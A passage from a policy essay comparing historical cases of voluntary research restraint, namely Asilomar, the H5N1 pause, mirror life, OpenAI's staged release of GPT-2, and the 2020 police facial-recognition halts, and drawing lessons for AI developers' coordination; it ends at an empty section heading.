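About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium. Some wanted few restrictions or none. When Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without the strict categories that one working group had proposed, Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

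Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted the idea of breeding bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. This made agreement easier because it gave researchers something to do about the danger besides wait. Those at the meeting agreed to make the safer strains freely available.

On the last morning of the Asilomar conference, the participants approved a provisional statement with only four or five hands raised against it. The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk.

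| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make an organism more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
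| High | Work that could make an organism severely harmful | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Scientists were still to defer a few kinds of experiment, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, those with toxin genes, and those that involved growing more than 10 litres of any culture able to make a harmful product. But they could now do the kind of experiment that Berg had given up in 1971, if they used suitably weakened bacteria and moderate-risk containment.

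The day after the meeting closed, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules. One man's decision had now led to common rules for every laboratory with federal support. NIH published full guidelines in mid-1976.

Scientists probably kept to the moratorium partly because their field was small. Most of the leading figures knew one another, and scientists judged one another's grant applications and papers, so anyone who ignored the letter would soon have needed the approval of people who had signed it. Many also needed Cohen's plasmid, and requesting it could reveal their plans. NIH's power over grants cannot explain why they complied, because NIH had no rules on recombinant DNA until the moratorium was over, but the expectation of government rules may have helped. On the third evening at Asilomar, lawyers told the scientists about their liability for accidents and suggested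 that the Labor Department might end up regulating them. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

Grant funding mattered more after the halt ended. The new rules lasted for years and could be expensive to follow, since they required some researchers to use special facilities that few universities had. Researchers might not have kept a promise to each other for long at that expense, but grant conditions applied until NIH changed them. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than people had feared. Berg and Singer reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995.

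### The race for insulin

Researchers had more reason to break the NIH rules once their work could make money. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups raced to make bacteria produce human insulin. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF used a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. His group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the material until March, and eventually destroyed it. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

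The rules applied only to federally funded work, so a company could ignore them. Genentech instead worked outside their strictest category. NIH required the highest containment for experiments with natural human insulin DNA, because such DNA might carry unknown viruses. Boyer had chemists build the gene from scratch, which avoided both the risk and the requirement. Genentech's bacteria made human insulin in 1978, ahead of competitors who had used natural genes. Yi argues that without Asilomar the race might have ended differently. Genentech complied with the rules, and its method may have been safer than using natural genes, but the case shows that a common rule can redirect competition without slowing it.

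OODA Loop's *beneath the biotech boom* notes that the Asilomar ideas were meant for academic research and that standards for industry came later. Towns and cities set some of those standards. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules helped the industry operate in the Boston area, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Companies may prefer rules they can plan around to a public dispute over whether they should be allowed to exist.

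Patent licensing offered another way to get companies to follow the NIH guidelines. Responding to criticism of the patent, Cohen said in 1976 that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow them. But Niels Reimers, the Stanford official in charge of the patent application, had already conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own conduct, not patent rights.

### Was Asilomar narrow and self-interested?

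Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, writes that Asilomar has acquired a "near-mythic" status as a model of scientists governing themselves. Some of the objections to it date from the meeting itself. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the participants an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely alone, and that the halt should continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss it. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military use. The organisers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who controls research, but decided against it.

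Berg and Singer replied twenty years later that they had narrowed the agenda on purpose, because time was short, human genetic engineering was still speculative, and a possible danger to public health was urgent. That is a reasonable defence for leaving out the subjects Baltimore excluded, but a weaker one for leaving out commerce. Stanford's patent application was already three months old when the meeting opened. Berg knew about it and, according to Yi, worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

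The charge of self-interest also has some merit. Curtiss said at a 1976 NIH hearing that people might see scientists who did this research as having a stake in the rules for it. Berg and Singer themselves count avoiding restrictive national legislation among the results. But self-interest also helps explain why restraint spread. Scientists who expected outsiders to impose something worse had a reason to accept limits and to press their colleagues to do the same. The drawback was that the people with the most to gain from the research decided how much risk was acceptable, and on which questions.

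The moratorium also alarmed the public, which the scientists had not foreseen. Cohen remembers newspapers writing hopefully about gene cloning until the moratorium, when they abruptly began to focus on its dangers. People reasoned that if the researchers themselves were worried, the risk must be terrible. Years of hearings, local disputes and draft legislation followed, over hazards that never materialised. A laboratory deciding today whether to announce a worry could fairly conclude from this that it is easier to say nothing.

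### Bird flu: a pause without a common rule

By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That December, the US government asked the journals Nature and Science to publish the teams' main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

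A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) lists all 39. In their letter, quoted in The Independent, they said that their laboratories were safe and that governments needed time to discuss the work.

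They had another reason to pause. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that Fouchier acknowledged he was worried that governments might stop the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The US institute that had paid for both studies welcomed the pause. Unlike Berg in 1971, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done the experiments and were postponing the next ones. The announcement was also joint from the start, so it is closer to an agreement organised by two leading laboratories than to a case of competitors copying one.

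When the 60 days ran out, the signatories extended the pause to allow time for safety reviews. But governments disagreed about how much containment such viruses required. Canada decided in January 2012 that they required the highest level, level 4, while a Dutch commission considered the enhanced level 3 laboratory in Rotterdam adequate. In October, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that researchers with permission from their own governments and institutions should resume without waiting for the rest.

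The group declared the pause over in January 2013, a year after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues said they were ending it because its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The researchers also saw a risk in waiting. Kawaoka told a press conference that the ferret strain needed only nine mutations, two of which were already circulating in the wild, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. He and his colleagues wanted to know what to look for if such a virus could arise naturally.

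The voluntary halt was meant to allow time for a decision, but it expired because nobody had the authority to make that decision for everyone. At Asilomar, the scientists had agreed on safeguards, and the main funder adopted them the next day. In 2013 there was no shared standard to adopt, so with each extension, researchers in countries that had finished their reviews were expected to wait for countries that had not.

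The pause had also covered only the 39 scientists who signed it and a single kind of virus. No government had joined it, and researchers could still make other viruses more transmissible. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, a different bird flu that had begun to infect people in China.

US funding restrictions held back research for longer than the scientists' voluntary pause did. When the voluntary pause ended, its signatories said that work in the United States, and US-funded work elsewhere, should wait until the US government had set its conditions. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House suspended new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked laboratories with other funding to stop voluntarily.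 The suspension lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system of review before funding. By early 2019, reviewers had cleared new projects for both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump tightened federal policy again with an executive order. It paused federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a germ more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society. It also ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries that the government judged to have inadequate oversight. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy, but the office missed the deadline. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which every American rule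 since 1976 has failed to cover.

### Mirror life: stopping before anyone is close

Scientists working on "mirror life" stopped much earlier. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth uses only one of each pair. Its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and its DNA of right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be an entire organism made of such molecules.

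Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell but gave up the goal after studying the risks with specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The group thought such an organism was probably at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody try to create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders make clear they would not pay for the attempt.

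The group presented its case to other scientists at meetings in 2025, including at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Much of the argument since has been about where research should stop. Mirror-image drugs are widely accepted. It is harder to decide whether to allow work on a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, because it would make such drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In China, Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University has spent years making mirror-image versions of the enzymes that copy and read DNA, with uses such as drug production in mind.

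It is too early to say that restraint on mirror life has spread. Scientists have widely endorsed the warning, but few laboratories were trying to build a mirror cell, so most of those who endorsed a halt had no such work to give up. Acting early still helps, because nobody has a finished organism to protect or customers waiting for it, and funders can refuse a future project more easily than they can cancel a current one. Restraint will require a sacrifice if a laboratory comes close to making a mirror ribosome and has to decide whether to continue.

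### Scientific and commercial competition

Scientists could hold back even though they seem to compete no less fiercely than companies, judging by Watson's threats to Lewis and Berg's displeasure at losing the first cloning of animal genes. They compete mainly for credit, which they earn by publishing, so someone who secretly did a forbidden experiment in 1974 would have had to confess to it to claim the discovery. Fredrickson calls experimental science the "antithesis of secrecy" for this reason.

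An AI company can gain from a system without revealing it, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress of this kind undoes agreements. Academic biologists were rewarded for publishing, which kept such secrecy short, but this protection was imperfect. Colleagues suspected that the UCSF group's published insulin experiment had not been done quite as described, because the paper appeared to leave only three weeks for the work after NIH certified the plasmid it named.

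When a halt covers every laboratory, it also protects scientists from losing credit for a deferred experiment to a rival, and all of them can resume when it ends. This removes much of the competition that drives the race in Gan's model. Berg did not have this protection when he stopped alone in 1971.

The laboratories of 1974 had no product revenue to lose either. Within two years of Asilomar, once insulin offered such revenue, members of the same small community began to cut corners and look for ways round the rules. Much else changed in those years, including growing confidence that the work was safe, so money may not be the whole explanation. Still, this is the closest these episodes come to comparing the same people with and without a commercial prize, and it does not support the hope that AI companies will behave like the scientists of 1974. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That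 Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that Berg doubted in 2008 that such a meeting could happen again.

Research grants gave governments leverage over biologists that they mostly lack over AI companies, which get their money from investment and sales. A large customer has some of the same leverage but may use it to punish restraint, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic. Even in biology, the leverage was limited, since it did not extend to Genentech, and in 2013 it delayed flu research in American laboratories while laboratories elsewhere could resume theirs.

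AI developers could more easily copy the practice of stating when a pause will end. The 1974 letter promised a meeting within months, so scientists knew the pause would not end their careers, and the meeting produced safeguards that allowed most of the work to resume. The flu researchers had an end date but no agreed safeguards, so when the date came they could only extend the pause or abandon it. AI companies' thresholds for biological risk resemble Asilomar's table in requiring stricter safeguards for greater danger, but each company writes its own, whereas every federally funded laboratory in the United States had to follow the same table after February 1975.

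## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019, it also set a date to reconsider. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) promised a public discussion of the decision in six months and mentioned biotechnology as a field with long experience of such debates. The biologists of 1974 had asked every laboratory to stop, but OpenAI made no such request. It hoped that its example would start a discussion about what AI researchers should publish.

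OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It could continue an opening sentence coherently for a page or more. However, only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others online. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

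OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI switched to a staged release, which it had not announced in February, and began sharing the largest versions early with selected partners.

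| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much smaller than the full model, which could produce deceptive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found no attempts at misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it only slightly more credible than the August version |

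(OpenAI first gave the three smaller counts as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures appear in accounts from the time.)

Four research institutions studied the larger models for OpenAI, and some of the results made the company warier. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell University study had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen among the model's outputs, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure measures what a human and GPT-2 could do together.

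Cornell also scored the versions for credibility out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI was more willing to release it. The larger increase had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI released in August.

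Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which is too low to rely on alone. If machines wrote 1% of the posts on a website and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 by machines and 495 by people. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

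The partners had found that people could misuse GPT-2 and that others would struggle to detect it. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. It also considered how soon others could build the same thing, and had argued in May that models like the 355-million-parameter version were "well within the reach of many actors already". A developer that reasons this way will withhold each version only until about the time its rivals catch up.

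### Who else held back

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news. In mid-2019 they put the smaller versions online and gave the largest only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams. Rowan Zellers, the PhD student who led the work, wrote in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay in The Gradient, that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this arrangement. Developers rarely acknowledge a competitor's influence so directly. Zellers still rejected much of OpenAI's reasoning, and most of his essay argues for openness.

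AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, explaining that this was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". AI21 therefore based its limit on what its competitors had released, while OpenAI was deciding what to release partly by what its competitors could build. Such limits can hold for a while, but they all rise as soon as one developer releases a larger model.

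Hugging Face, then a small developer of language tools, published a conversational demonstration based on GPT-2 but decided not to release a large version. OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they kept their copies private because of OpenAI's example or because they had no reason to publish them.

The decision with the fullest public record is that of Connor Leahy, a student who announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the full model and would release it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, using free computing power from a Google programme for researchers. He also published 11,000 words on why he disagreed with OpenAI and asked readers to change his mind.

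Three OpenAI employees talked to Leahy for an hour but did not quite persuade him to withhold his copy of GPT-2. He wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, changed his mind. Shlegeris's argument was mostly about future systems rather than GPT-2. He argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that before then researchers needed to get used to letting one another delay a release without ridicule. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release his copy.

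Leahy gave up very little by withholding his copy, because it turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. In *Addendum*, a note from the same day, he admitted several mistakes in his testing but maintained that the model's strength was not very important. That is fair for his argument about habits, but his decision is weak evidence about competitors in general, who would have to give up something that works. Some of his readers also suspected that respectful attention from people he admired had swayed him. Such attention would be less likely to sway a company with investors.

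### The replica and the larger models

In August OpenAI concluded from six months' experience that coordination was "difficult, but possible", because several organisations could train a model of GPT-2's full size and none had released one. Two days after OpenAI published this conclusion, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released a model of that size.

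Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that training their model used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied free. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on its model being hard to copy, but they had copied it with no previous experience of language modelling. They also considered such models the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. According to WIRED, they were also encouraged by OpenAI's own report, which had found the public half-size version roughly as good as the full model at writing fake news, suggesting that a full-size copy would add little danger.

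Zellers's team had restricted Grover's largest model but published the code for training it. This made Gokaslan and Cohen's work easier, and they adapted the code and kept most of its settings.

They had also tried to consult OpenAI by writing to the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, but got no reply; OpenAI's policy team was monitoring a different address. Leahy, who had announced his plan publicly, heard from OpenAI almost immediately. OpenAI had itself complained that it was unclear whom to approach in other organisations about unreleased work, whereas biologists in 1974 could look up the names on the letter.

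Salesforce, a business-software company, released a larger model the next month. *CTRL* (2019) describes it as the largest language model yet made public, with 1.63 billion parameters. Its developers rejected self-imposed moratoriums, arguing from historical evidence that these work badly for technologies with many uses. Before the release, they tried to anticipate malicious uses and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, to review their plans. They also published a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force. OpenAI was working with the same organisation on publication norms, so Salesforce followed some of the same procedure, though it did not withhold its model.

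CTRL also gave its users more control. They could make up a web address for a news story, with a date and a subject, and the model would write text to match. Zellers had argued that GPT-2 and Grover were of limited use to propagandists partly because it was hard to make them stick to a chosen message.

*MegatronLM*, from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a model with 8.3 billion parameters, 5.6 times as many as GPT-2. Nvidia had trained it on 512 of its own processors. The company published the code, but the trained model that Hugging Face lists for download has only 345 million parameters. This could reflect caution, or it could reflect convenience, since Nvidia had to split the large model across eight processors and few outsiders could have made much use of it. In either case, a well-funded competitor could use the code to train its own large model.

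By November, models larger than GPT-2 were public. OpenAI released its full version that month and said it had kept to its plan to give others an example of a complete staged release. Its August claim about coordination was true at the time, but that coordination depended on everyone who could build the model agreeing to withhold it, or at least not bothering to publish, and it ended when two graduates who disagreed released their own version.

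### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many AI researchers had disliked OpenAI's decision from the start, and some complained that it was marketing. OpenAI was a small laboratory, and withholding GPT-2 made it famous. Zellers pointed out that OpenAI had also let journalists see the full model at work while giving a weaker one to researchers trying to defend against it. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the idea of a gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, so he was objecting mainly to the publicity.

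Critics also thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. People could already write more persuasive lies than GPT-2 could. Grover identified GPT-2's news articles as fake 96% of the time without having trained on any of them. The Gradient essay argued that a serious propagandist would not need a published model, because training the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 and a government could afford something much bigger. If that was right, withholding GPT-2 mostly hindered people working on defenses. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

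OpenAI had some defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered misuse before release. OpenAI's best reply held even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create some because AI had none. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate, but she agreed that it might set a precedent.

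Mistakes don't matter much when practising on a fairly harmless model, but people who see a warning come to nothing may take the next one less seriously. Practising this way also limits what anyone can learn about competitors. Those who thought GPT-2 harmless had no safety reason to hold back, so OpenAI could learn only whether they would do so for practice. Some did, but they had little to lose by holding back at the time.

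Clark (2024) revisited the episode in *Import AI 375* five years later, when he was at Anthropic. He wrote that the misuses OpenAI had predicted did occur, but mostly much later and with far better models. The most disruptive use, filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, was one OpenAI had not listed. Clark also suspected that the slow release had backfired, and that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had just published the model, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

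OpenGPT-2 supports his argument, since its makers said they built it because OpenAI had not released its largest model. His other examples, CTRL and Grover, are less convincing. Salesforce wanted a model that users could steer, and Zellers's team wanted a detector, so both had reasons to build their models regardless of what OpenAI decided.

Withholding GPT-2 could not have kept it scarce for long. Clark estimated that training it cost up to $100,000 in 2019 and no more than about $500 in 2024. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the smallest version cost even less.

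### From staged release to paid access

Over the next few years, researchers proposed many ways to turn OpenAI's experiment into a norm. The Partnership on AI held a dinner with OpenAI on the subject in early 2019 and then ran a project on responsible publication. Zellers suggested that reviewers could examine a smaller version of a risky model and vote on whether its makers should release the full version. From 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asked authors to describe the possible harms of their work but did not ask them to withhold anything.

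*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who got early access to a model. Developers usually choose their own early testers, who may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. NIH had made the Asilomar statement compulsory, but no funder or regulator did the same for any of these ideas. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard length for the gap between stages. As an example of a stage that failed, it cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights (the trained parameters). The weights leaked after 12 days.

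Selling access spread much further than staged release did. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, through a paid interface. Customers sent in text and got the model's output back, but OpenAI never released the weights. It said that the revenue would pay for its research, that GPT-3 was too large for most people to run, and that selling access made it easier to respond to misuse. AI21 Labs and Cohere were selling access to their own models by the end of 2021, and Anthropic later did the same.

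Selling access to a model is safer than releasing its weights in one respect, because the company can see what customers do with the model and cut them off. But a paid interface also makes a capability easier to use. Clark observed that much of the troublesome use of AI had grown with very simple products such as ChatGPT, because few people have the skill to run a large model themselves. OpenAI originally feared that people would produce deceptive text in bulk. Companies that sell access have made bulk text available to far more people than the GPT-2 weights ever could have, although under supervision.

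Other companies followed so readily for commercial reasons. A developer that can charge for access usually earns more by keeping its weights than by giving them away, whether or not its rivals keep theirs. In the two-by-two games, this raises both payoffs for withholding above the corresponding payoffs for releasing. A developer then has reason to withhold without an agreement, trust that a rival will reciprocate, or even a belief that the model is dangerous. Withholding would stop being profitable only if a rival gave away something good enough to take most of the customers.

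The spread of paid access is poor evidence of a norm of withholding dangerous models, because a company that keeps its weights private in order to sell access would do so even if it thought its model harmless. The GPT-2 case is somewhat better evidence of OpenAI's motives, because in early 2019 the company had no language product to protect, and withholding the full model brought it ridicule as well as attention.

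Developers who weren't selling access to their models often chose differently. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, two years after deciding not to release his copy of GPT-2, Leahy describes how he and a group of volunteers called EleutherAI were trying to build a model like GPT-3 and release it openly. He had held back in 2019 to protect researchers who delay a release while they check for harm. OpenAI was no longer delaying GPT-3 for that reason, since anyone it approved could pay to use it.

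Meta, which makes its money from advertising, had little revenue to lose by giving models away and could weaken rivals that charged for theirs. It moved cautiously at first. In 2022 it let anyone download the smaller versions of its OPT model but gave the largest only to researchers who applied, much as Zellers's team had done with Grover. It restricted the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked within about a week. That July it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

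The companies' choices thus matched their sources of income fairly closely, although differing views of the danger may also have influenced them. Separating the two influences would require a case where a company held back a product that customers were ready to buy.

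## Facial recognition for police: IBM, Amazon and Microsoft in 2020

In June 2020, IBM announced that it was leaving the facial recognition business. Two days later, Amazon stopped letting police departments use the facial recognition software it had been selling them. The next day, Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police without a federal law governing it. Google had announced something similar eighteen months earlier, but its large rivals had kept selling.

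Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with those from other pictures. One-to-one matching checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many matching searches a database for the faces most like an unknown one. Police use it to identify suspects. It can also help find a missing child or let a government track people through a crowd, and a wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

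### Google's decision in 2018

In December 2018, Google said that "unlike some other companies" it would not offer general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud business until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The statement came near the end of a blog post about AI projects in Asia that dealt mostly with screening diabetics for eye disease. According to IAPP's *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech*, Google did not specify the questions or say whether it would refuse police and military customers.

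Google gave rivals very little to copy. Unlike the biologists of 1974, it set no date to reconsider, published no criteria and asked nobody to join it. It was also declining to launch a product, whereas Amazon or Microsoft would have had to withdraw one. And by contrasting itself with "some other companies", Google was using its restraint partly as a selling point, which would lose value if its competitors showed the same restraint.

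Microsoft was already fairly cautious. Its president, Brad Smith, told NPR that the technology could make mass surveillance possible, in an interview carried by WPSU (2019). Microsoft also turned down a Californian police department that wanted to identify people in real time through body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Amazon defended police use. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told reporters in September 2019 that he wanted regulation but that the technology had such positive uses that "you don't want to put the brakes on it", according to Consumer Reports. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* placed Google's position closer to Microsoft's than to Amazon's.

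Public unease and pressure from employees both existed in 2018, so neither alone can explain the difference. Brookings (2018) surveyed 2,000 American internet users that September and found that 50% viewed facial recognition software unfavourably and 27% favourably. In a letter to Google published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, a coalition reminded the company that its employees expected it to take moral responsibility for how others used its technology.

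### Four days in June

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress about police reform and said that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* (Bernoff) reproduces the letter in full. IBM told The Verge that it would also stop researching and developing the technology (Peters 2020, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*).

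On 10 June, Amazon published a two-paragraph announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. It said it hoped a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". The next day, Smith made Microsoft's promise at an online Washington Post event.

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ruled out | General-purpose facial recognition for any customer, including research and development | Police use of its facial recognition service, Rekognition | Sales to US police departments |
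| For how long | No end date | One year | Until a federal law "grounded in human rights" |
| What it still allowed | Support for existing clients | All other use, including by groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims | Sales to other customers |

IBM's promise was the broadest, although the words "general purpose" left room for systems built to order. Amazon's was the shortest, and it barely counts as withholding because the company never described its product as dangerous. Microsoft tied its promise to the passage of a law, which it could influence but not control, so it had a reason to lobby for a law it could accept. The ACLU's Matt Cagle accused Microsoft of already lobbying in several states for bills that he thought would "legitimize and expand" police use, according to Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon*.

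### Why restraint spread this time

Public attention had changed most. Selling to police had been one of many controversies for technology companies, but during the protests it became a position on the country's main political question. On the day of IBM's letter, Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that would have blocked real-time facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras, as BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police* reported.

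IBM's exit made any large company that stayed in the market more conspicuous. In the two-by-two games, this lowers the payoff for releasing while a rival withholds, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Google's quiet announcement in 2018 had not put this pressure on other companies.

Research on error rates gave critics a specific complaint. In 2019 Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that Rekognition was almost flawless on light-skinned faces but often mistook darker-skinned women for men, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*. Their study tested how well the software judged a person's sex, whereas police use it to match faces. A study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was closer to police work. According to Government Technology, the ACLU cited it as finding that facial recognition software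 misidentified African-American and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white people. That figure describes the worst case, not a typical product.

Amazon disputed the 2019 study and kept defending police use, so the research alone did not change its policy. But during protests about how police treated Black people, evidence that the software made more mistakes with Black faces was much harder to dismiss as a technical disagreement.

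Investors had also been pressing Amazon. On 27 May, two weeks before the halt, its shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products. Access Now, a digital rights group, said the halt followed years of pressure from investors and campaigners, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

Above all, holding back cost the companies little. IBM's facial recognition business did not earn significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited in a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Smith said Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to US police departments anyway. Amazon had more to lose because it had police customers, but it kept the rest of Rekognition's business and promised to suspend police use for only a year. Exposure, in Askell and colleagues' sense, was therefore low for IBM and Microsoft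 and probably for Amazon too.

### How much of it was imitation

IBM and Microsoft had both been moving this way before the three companies made similar announcements within four days, so the timing doesn't by itself show imitation. A person familiar with IBM's decision told Reuters that the company had made it over a period of months, so the process probably began before the protests, even if they affected its outcome or timing. Smith said that Microsoft had "focused on this issue for two years", though he also said it was important to see what IBM and Amazon had done. His announcement added a public promise to continue a practice that Microsoft could otherwise have dropped without anyone noticing.

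Amazon is the company most likely to have imitated IBM, because it changed what it did. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* described the halt, which came two days after IBM's letter, as a reversal of Amazon's long-time defence of police use. But the protests and the bill in Congress were also putting pressure on Amazon, and its statement mentioned Congress but not IBM. IBM's example may have affected which week Amazon acted more than whether it acted.

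### What became of the three promises

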